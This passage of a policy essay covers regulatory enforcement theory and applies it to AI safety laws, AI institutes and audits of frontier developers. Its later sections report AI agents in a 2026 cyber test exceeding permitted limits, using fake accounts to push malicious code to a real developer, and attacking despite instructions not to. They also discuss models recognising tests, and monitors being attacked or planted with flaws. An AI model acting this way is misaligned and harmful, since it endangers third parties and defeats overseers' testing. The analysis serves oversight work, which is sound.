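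The opposite happens if the agency gets better at finding small faults in cooperative firms but no better at catching evasive ones. In the same example, the required value rises to 0.92. Part of a firm's reward for cooperating is that inspectors leave it alone, and the firm loses that reward if the agency uses all the time it saves to inspect it more closely.

### Rare visits and mixed signals

Cooperation breaks down if the firm doesn't expect a next period. If a company with a w of 0.8 has a 40 per cent chance of closing each year, its w falls to 0.48, and in the simple example it stops cooperating. The same applies to a manager who expects to change jobs soon, or to an oil platform near the end of its life, when its equipment is oldest.

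Rare inspections have a similar effect. If a year's delay reduces a payoff to 0.8 of its value, two years reduce it to 0.64, three to 0.51 and four to 0.41. A firm in the simple example would therefore evade if the agency took four years to notice. Scholz cites figures from the early 1980s showing that the federal workplace safety agency had 1,515 sites for every inspector, while a California dairy agency had 63. An inspector making 150 visits a year would need about ten years to visit 1,515 sites.

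Inspectors also miss things when they visit. Suppose the firm earns 5 each year until the agency catches it, and 1 a year forever after that. With a w of 0.8, cooperating is still worth 15. If the agency has a 50 per cent chance each year of catching the firm, evading is worth 11.7. At 25 per cent, evading and cooperating are worth the same, and at 20 per cent evading is worth 16.1. A firm that can cut its chance of being caught from 50 to 20 per cent by forging records therefore has a reason to stop cooperating. This is why forgery calls for a tougher response than the fault it hides.

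Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion won't work on a determined cheat the agency will never see again, such as a traveller who breaks customs rules in a foreign country. But they point out that the state doesn't have the resources to punish every minor offence either. An agency that rarely visits a firm needs other sources of information, such as compulsory reports, outside auditors or the firm's workers.

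The game also assumes that each side understands what the other has done. A firm may take a routine visit as a punishment, or a friendly letter as a sign of weakness. People within a company may also see the same action differently. Safety directors at coal mines often took inspectors aside and showed them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, because they knew it would pay if the inspector insisted. An order that helped the safety director may have looked like an attack to head office.

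This is one of the clearest ways outside pressure can strengthen a firm's own risk staff. It depends on inspectors being friendly enough that people tell them about the problem, and tough enough to get it fixed. An agency can reduce misunderstandings by telling senior managers in writing which step of the pyramid the firm is on, why, and what would move it down.

Even a clear signal can fail if people think the rule is wrong. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that tit-for-tat enforcement is more likely to work where the regulator has a lasting ability to bring the law and local morality closer together. This hypothesis is plausible, because someone who believes a rule is unjust will see a larger fine as more unjust.

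In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) writes that agencies have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Mascini thinks the pyramid appealed to officials partly because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they wanted anyway. An agency should therefore record why it moved a firm up or down the pyramid, so that "responsive" regulation doesn't just mean that inspectors do as they like.

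### Unions and campaign groups

Frequent contact helps an inspector and a firm cooperate, but it also makes the inspector easier to win over. The Australian study found that agencies prosecuted less when they regulated fewer companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when more inspectors had worked in the industry. That could be because the two sides had learned to cooperate, or because the companies had captured the agency, so that it served them instead of the public. Rotating inspectors makes capture harder, but it also breaks up useful relationships.

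Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against capture by giving a union or an environmental group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. They call this "tripartism". In a unionised workplace, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, ask questions at the closing meeting and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector did nothing about a serious hazard, the representative could take the firm to court. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had reformed their workplace safety laws along these lines, with minor variations.

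On the offshore platform, a safety representative could have told the auditor that the supervisor was on shore on 3 May. The representative would also notice if the auditor let the firm off too easily. The firm would then have to win over both of them, or five parties if there were four outside groups. It might succeed, but group members who suspected a deal could replace their leaders or start a new group.

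Such groups may prefer fighting a firm to getting it to improve. A campaigner can gain supporters by suing a firm that has just agreed to improve, and the firm would then have less reason to cooperate next time. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that groups often behave this way because they have no part in the decisions. A group that can't tell which firms are cheating does best to attack them all. If it could see the evidence, it would have a reason to concentrate on the firms that cheat.

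They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical, and a later study by Scholz provides some evidence against it. The study covered 34 American states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But it measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed, and workers may complain more because enforcement is bad. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in negotiations with the regulator and the firm.

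Firms will tell the regulator less if everything they say goes to the union. American drug companies made this argument when they persuaded officials not to ask for their internal quality reports. A sensible compromise would be to give the safety representative everything the agency finds and every promise the firm makes, but let the agency keep some voluntary reports confidential. In workplaces without a union, a lone representative has nowhere to turn for technical or legal help. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the government could pay for it.

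### What inspections and penalties achieve

The best evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from California, where the safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firm survival.

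Inspectors, like bank supervisors, normally go where they expect trouble, and random selection avoids this problem. The study measured harm, so it can't show whether employers got better at finding hazards or just fixed what the inspector pointed out. It also can't show whether inspectors should start gently, because it compared inspection with no inspection.

In a systematic review of occupational health and safety enforcement, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. These findings raise doubts about starting with persuasion.

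But an inspection can end without a penalty because the inspector was lenient or because there was little wrong. Workplaces in good order have less room to improve, so the comparison may make leniency look worse than it is. A fairer test would randomly fine some firms and only warn others for the same violation.

An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, reached less certain conclusions. It found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the evidence is of low or very low quality. Both reviews looked at injuries, and neither establishes how enforcement affects firms' own risk management.

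Inspectors don't need to fine a firm on their first visit, but an agency that never issues fines shouldn't expect its visits to reduce injuries much. Since no agency can visit every firm, Tompa suggested to The Safety Mag that regulators publicise the consequences of breaking the rules and perhaps the names of offenders.

### When firms keep their promises

A firm whose system has failed will usually promise to do better. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when firms act on such promises. From 1993 to 2003, they followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. They measured both what the plants did to comply and the results.

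Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep punishment in the background. They cite psychological experiments, mostly with children and students, in which people were less likely to adopt a rule as their own when the pressure to obey it was obvious. A simpler explanation is that plants under threat make promises to end the threat, whether or not they intend to keep them.

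Plants with a poor record were much less likely to follow through. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found the same divide in abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure closer to harm. On average, plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer of these events. The evidence for this was strong among plants with clean records, but the study found no evidence of it among plants with a history of problems.

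The firm with the false maintenance log belongs in the second group. The agency shouldn't accept another promise from that firm as the main remedy, and the agency should start higher up the enforcement pyramid with any firm that has broken such promises before.

Toffel and Short also found that regulators watched self-policing plants less. This is a natural reward, and Scholz's game suggests that firms need one. But if plants keep their promises because regulators are watching, watching them less could slowly remove their reason to do so. An agency could make fewer routine visits to these plants but keep a few unannounced ones.

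Australia is the obvious place to test the whole theory, since much of it began there. Since 1991, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission has encouraged, and sometimes forced, companies to set up internal compliance programmes. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses about what they had put in place. The survey is one of the few attempts to measure internal capability directly, but it relies on companies' own accounts, and some of the programmes may exist only for show.

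Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, although it was built on plenty of evidence. One difficulty is deciding what counts as responsive. Nielsen and Parker separate a tit-for-tat version from one based on restorative justice, which puts more weight on repairing the harm. On the platform, the first would mean a fine that rises until the firm fixes its permit system. The second might bring the supervisor, the crew and the managers together to work out what went wrong and how to put it right. A study that combined the two could find no effect even if one of them worked.

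The commission's reputation does not easily settle the question. Its former chair, Allan Fels, used the media aggressively against companies that broke the law, and Australians disagreed sharply about whether this helped. Parker and Nielsen argue in *The Fels Effect* that each camp relied on a one-sided theory, either that regulators succeed through conflict and deterrence or that they succeed through cooperation.

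### Looking beyond the firm's last move

Under tit for tat, an agency responds only to whether the firm complied last time. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should also respond to the firm's attitudes and culture, the institutions around it, the way different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. Inflexibility can limit a regulator's ability to do this, whatever theory it follows. They describe a government department that struggled to adjust its inspections because it was so inflexible in deploying its staff.

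Their list would help the agency in the platform example. Suppose the locks keep going missing because the firm pays its maintenance contractor for each finished job, and locking a pump takes time. The agency could raise the fine repeatedly without changing what the contractor's workers do at night, so it would do better to ask about the contract. It should also check whether its fines have made the crew stop reporting near misses, because the fines would then be undermining another of its regulatory tools.

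Braithwaite has developed the theory in ways that answer some of these criticisms. *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (Braithwaite 2021) describes responsive regulation as moving among strategies instead of choosing the best one. If fines fail, the agency tries something else, and the pyramid is mainly a way of deciding what to try next. For agencies too weak to take on a powerful corporation alone, Braithwaite proposes "networked escalation", in which the regulator brings in more partners as it moves up the pyramid. An agency that isn't in a position to close the platform might get the company's insurer, union and foreign regulators to put pressure on it.

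These changes make the theory more realistic but also harder for a firm to follow. Scholz recommended tit for tat partly because it is simple enough for the other side to recognise quickly. If the agency weighs culture, institutions and half a dozen tools before each decision, the firm may be unable to predict what will happen if it cheats. The agency can do this analysis when it decides what to demand and still give the firm a simple rule. If the firm fixes the problem by a set date, the agency will visit less often, and if it misses the date, the agency will move to the next step.

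## What AI laws and institutes check now

Governments have started to apply parts of meta-regulation to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require these companies to manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking computers on its own. In practice, each company writes a safety framework that explains how it assesses these risks and what it will do about them. As of December 2026, no public body has to approve a framework before the company releases a model. AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models or study their safety, mostly examine the models and rarely examine how companies manage risk.

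### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission expects these duties to apply to only a few companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four of these duties: testing the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

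On their own, these duties are about as loose as telling a mine operator to take "appropriate measures" against roof falls. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes them more specific. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

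Under that chapter, a company sets out in a framework how much risk it will accept, and sends the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. By the time it releases a model, it normally sends the office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. In most cases, both the company's own staff and qualified outsiders must test the model. At least once a year, the company reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. This review is the closest thing in the code to a system audit, but the company does it itself.

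The model report resembles a British offshore safety case, except that the company can release the model while the AI Office is still reading.

The code is more detailed about risk staff than either American law. It sets out separate roles for roughly the same three lines of defence that banks use, and for the board above them. The company must give the people in these roles enough money and authority, and must not punish workers who take concerns to the authorities. But the company doesn't have to tell the AI Office when a manager overrules the risk staff, which was the central requirement of Braithwaite's scheme.

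The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### California and New York

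California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only if the developer earns over $500 million a year. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The assessments cover models that the company uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

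SB 53 also makes a large developer follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. This is half of Braithwaite's proposal, since the company's own rules are enforceable but nobody decides beforehand whether they are strict enough. A broken promise to stop work if a model passes a named test is easier to prove than a broken promise to "consider further safeguards", so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. Outsiders can read the framework and complain, though the company may black out trade secrets and security details. It must keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't routinely send a copy to any official.

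The law's whistleblower section comes unusually close to protecting an internal risk function. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Engineers on other teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

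The text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when the legislature first passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and model reports the act now requires as identical to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

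The main difference is who reads the reports. New York is setting up an office to do this inside its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write further rules. Davis Polk, a law firm, explains that the office and the Attorney General will each enforce parts of the Act. The department already examines how banks and insurers manage risk, so it has staff who know what a system audit involves, even if few of them know much about AI. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version would have given the Attorney General access to each company's unredacted safety plan.

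| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
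| Set the duty | Assess and reduce systemic risk; under the code, write a framework and a report on each model | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model | As in California |
| Who reads and approves | The AI Office reads; nobody approves before release | The public reads, and an emergency office receives risk assessments; nobody approves | The public and a new state office read; nobody approves |
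| Audit the system | The company reviews itself every year; the AI Office can demand documents | No outside audit; the company describes its use of outside assessors | No outside audit so far; the office can write rules |
| Check the figures | The AI Office can test models; the code usually requires outside testers | No state testing, but false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal | As in California |
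| Protect risk staff | The code requires separate roles, resources and no retaliation; EU whistleblower law also applies | No retaliation against risk staff who report dangers; an anonymous channel at large developers | No section of its own; general state employment law applies |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
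| Respond to failure | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The auditing row is the emptiest. All three laws require companies to document how they manage risk, but none provides for an auditor to trace how a company handles a particular hazard. The maximum penalties also differ widely. A company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe but at most $1 million for a violation in California, which is less than an hour of its revenue.

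### What the institutes can demand

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. It has no legal power to demand a model or a document, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". The companies can therefore decide what it sees and when. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that it had not publicly explained why. OpenAI let the institute test its new model, Astra, in the same week. By October the institute had access to Mythos 5.1 and was using it in its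 experiments.

Most of the institute's published work tests products, measuring whether models can carry out cyberattacks, rebuild biological software or cheat in tests. Some of its work in 2026 dealt more directly with companies' own controls. In July it described attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models, which is like slipping an understrength drug sample into a laboratory to see whether anyone reports it. In October it published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, though it can't make anyone adopt them.

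The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes standards but doesn't regulate. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2026 it tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with the British institute and found that the model trailed the leading American ones in cyber capability.

The American government has stronger powers elsewhere. Jones reports that in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's earlier Mythos models, and the Trump administration temporarily banned their export. Such a ban is close to the top of an enforcement pyramid, but there were no lesser steps below it and no published duty that the company had broken.

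Only the EU AI Office can legally demand access to both a model and the records of how the company manages its risks. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell whether it will examine companies' systems or mainly check that companies have submitted their documents.

### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 the UK institute was testing how well AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, and found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

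XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted limits, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that a real developer maintained, and used fake accounts to press for approval. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real harm.

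The institute's own controls had failed too. Some of the exercises contained errors that put the intended solution off limits, so an agent could not succeed without breaking the rules. The institute has since cut internet access in such tests.

On 23 October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced a fuller study of Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation without internet access. They paused the model just before it submitted the code and edited its notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added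 a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises to find out whether this was a freak event. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 never did.

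Anthropic appears to have fixed the problem, and XenoSpectrum reports that the company suggests better training may have helped. But the later models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test is like the drug plant that knew the date of its government inspection.

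The researchers could read the models' full written reasoning, which is deep access for a product test. They suspected that Anthropic's training had favoured finishing the task over staying within limits, but they had no information about that training. They could therefore describe the fault in great detail but not explain why the company's own checks had failed to stop it.

### How Anthropic responded

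Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company's first changes. Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built software that blocks an agent trying to break out of a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to keep tests off the internet by default, monitor them as they run, and make sure every exercise has a solution. Its study of the British incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on the same day as the institute's. Both teams found that Mythos 5 behaved badly, but they had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their conclusions were not fully independent.

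An auditor would find some good signs here. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests for other faults and found several environments that it had set up wrongly, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It also disclosed that in April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. In some cases its staff had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

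But the company did not find the problem through its routine checks. On 30 July, before the institute's report, Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during tests run by a contractor. It had looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Until then it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the tester's setup of the test. The case shows how a company can leave a hazard to the outsider handling it, though it does not prove crowding out.

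The changes came within weeks of bad publicity, and the evidence for them is mostly Anthropic's own account. The institute studied the model but did not assess whether the new monitoring works. Several companies had similar incidents that summer, so Anthropic might have made the same changes without the institute. To show that Anthropic's internal capability had improved, someone would have to record which faults its own staff find and which outsiders find first, over several years and several kinds of hazard. Anthropic has signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate its July incidents. According to Anthropic, METR can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

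### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR's other work for Anthropic comes closer to checking a company's own risk figures. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the updated review described.

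The next Risk Report, in August, received two reviews with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk of models acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but couldn't check the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and its comments led only to minor changes.

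Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had voluntarily begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", following a public pledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

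This disagreement is valuable because a company that sets its own threshold has an interest in deciding that it hasn't crossed it. The company can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. There may be good scientific reasons for the updates, but an approving agency would have heard those reasons before the thresholds changed. The report also includes a review by Claude of one of its risk assessments, which should not count as an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

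Readers can't reproduce most of METR's reasoning. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. The public can't read full toxics plans in Massachusetts either, but state inspectors can.

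METR's reviews seem to have changed what Anthropic writes and how much it shows outsiders, but they don't show that Anthropic has become better at finding or controlling risks. A better-argued report may reflect better analysis, or Anthropic may have learned what METR looks for, as the Sydney metal manufacturers may have done with their safety auditors. METR's milder verdict in November doesn't show improvement either, because METR was judging different models with different evidence. Anthropic also chose its reviewer and can end the arrangement, which Gujarat's factories could no longer do once the state assigned their auditors.

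Reviews that cover several companies at once are a partial answer. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Repeating the same review every year would show more about lasting change than separate reviews would, provided no company could drop out after a bad result.

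### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident the company had disclosed in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A ruling on that claim could fill a gap in SB 53, which punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly as an event that kills or injures people or in which a model deceives its own developer to escape control. An attack on another company's computers that hurts nobody might not count. In a liability case, a court can consider what a careful developer would have done, regardless of what OpenAI promised. The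 court has not yet ruled, and both sides can find experts to defend their view of "adequate", as companies once did with "true and fair" accounts.

The case could strengthen or weaken the position of risk staff at other developers. A company that expects to be held liable for weak safeguards has more reason to listen when its staff warn about them. But a written warning is also good evidence that an attack was foreseeable, so the company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it down. Much will depend on whether the court is more lenient toward a company that looked for the danger and acted on what it found than toward one that never looked.

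## How an AI institute could audit developers' risk systems

No public body yet audits how an AI developer manages its risks, but lawyers, researchers and the head of one developer have proposed ways to do it. They disagree mostly about who should audit and whether the auditor should be able to stop a release.

### The proposals

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for rules that prescribe a design or a result. It proposes management-based regulation instead, in which a regulator or an outside auditor could review each firm's plan for managing risk. One example is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her. Coglianese and Crum speculate that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. The example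 shows how an auditor could improve a firm's testing without running the tests.

Coglianese and Crum's argument is weaker for the most advanced models. A film recommender and a self-driving car have little in common, but the few companies that build the most advanced models make similar products and worry about similar disasters, so a regulator could write some specific rules for all of them. Coglianese and Crum would themselves add specific rules where the right precaution is obvious, and might require a firm to get the regulator's approval for its plan where an AI system has a bad record.

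Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers need internal audit, the third of the three lines, to tell the board whether their risk management works. Schuett warns that internal audit slows things down, can be captured by senior managers, and needs people who can recognise a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the audit team should cover, how much technical information it needs, whether to use outsiders, and how often it should report. An institute could save a lot of work by checking a sample of this team's audits, much as Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to concentrate on a company's own inspectors.

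In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which was the best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, where auditors have more access and take less on trust, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation.

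Several people on the paper's long author list work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the demand for private audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different American proposal, thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because it would have only about five frontier labs to cover.

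In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for an AI law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could block its release or internal use. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The last two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. One suggestion is that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days.

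An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have at least one independent evaluator review each developer's risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Assigning auditors to companies was only one of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

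Companies have begun arranging outside evaluation before any such system exists. In September 2026 the leading American labs signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to reassure those businesses about the technology.

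### Capture and independence

David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He argues that large labs can afford the fixed costs but start-ups can't, and that the plan makes no sense for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves.

Fixed costs favour large companies. If an audit costs $5 million in fees and staff time, it takes 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and half from one that earns $10 million. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold like California's $500 million would keep the cost to 1 per cent of revenue or less for the rest. But the exemption creates a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

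Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That is a good reason to keep a developer from choosing its auditor, the claims the auditor checks or the pass mark, but not to reject audits altogether. Most developers would find audits easier to accept if they could set the terms themselves.

SE Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of embedded evaluators, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with ties that close might have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't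 remove its supervisors if it dislikes their report. A public institute with legal powers would solve this problem, but one that works by invitation would not, however well it paid its staff.

### An audit before a release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in ten weeks, and the institute has the power to audit it first. The institute picks two claims from the developer's safety framework:

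1. The safeguards block at least 98 per cent of requests for help in making a biological weapon.
2. The developer's review finds at least 90 per cent of serious flaws in a model and its safeguards before release.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. So the institute would often have to begin by asking the developer what result would show that a claim was wrong.

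For the first claim, the auditor asks for the test that produced the number. The developer's team sent the model 2,000 dangerous requests, and the safeguards blocked 1,970, or 98.5 per cent. She checks whether the team dropped any requests from the list, and whether it tested the same model and safeguards that customers will get. Then she picks 200 of the requests at random and runs them again. Four get through, close to the three or so expected at the reported rate, so the developer seems to have reported its test honestly.

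Next, the institute's biologists write 200 new requests of the same kind, and 18 get through. If the safeguards blocked 98 per cent, the chance of that many would be less than one in a million. The true share that gets through is probably between 5 and 14 per cent. The developer's engineers may have kept adjusting the safeguards until they passed the developer's own list. But the new requests may be harder, so the institute mixes the two lists and asks an outside biologist, who doesn't know which is which, to rate them. If the biologist rates them as equally hard, the claim has failed. The institute should then show the developer only a few of the 18 requests and keep the rest for a second test, because a developer that had all of them could block those and little else.

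The second claim is about the developer's staff, so more tests of the model won't settle it. The institute plants 20 flaws in a copy of the system that no customer can reach. In one, the safeguards ignore requests in a particular language. In another, a monitor stops reading very long records before the end. A third is a training task that rewards the model for cheating. Only two people at the developer know about the exercise. The institute leaves a sealed list of the flaws with a third party so nobody can later dispute what it planted. The reviewers then work as usual for six weeks.

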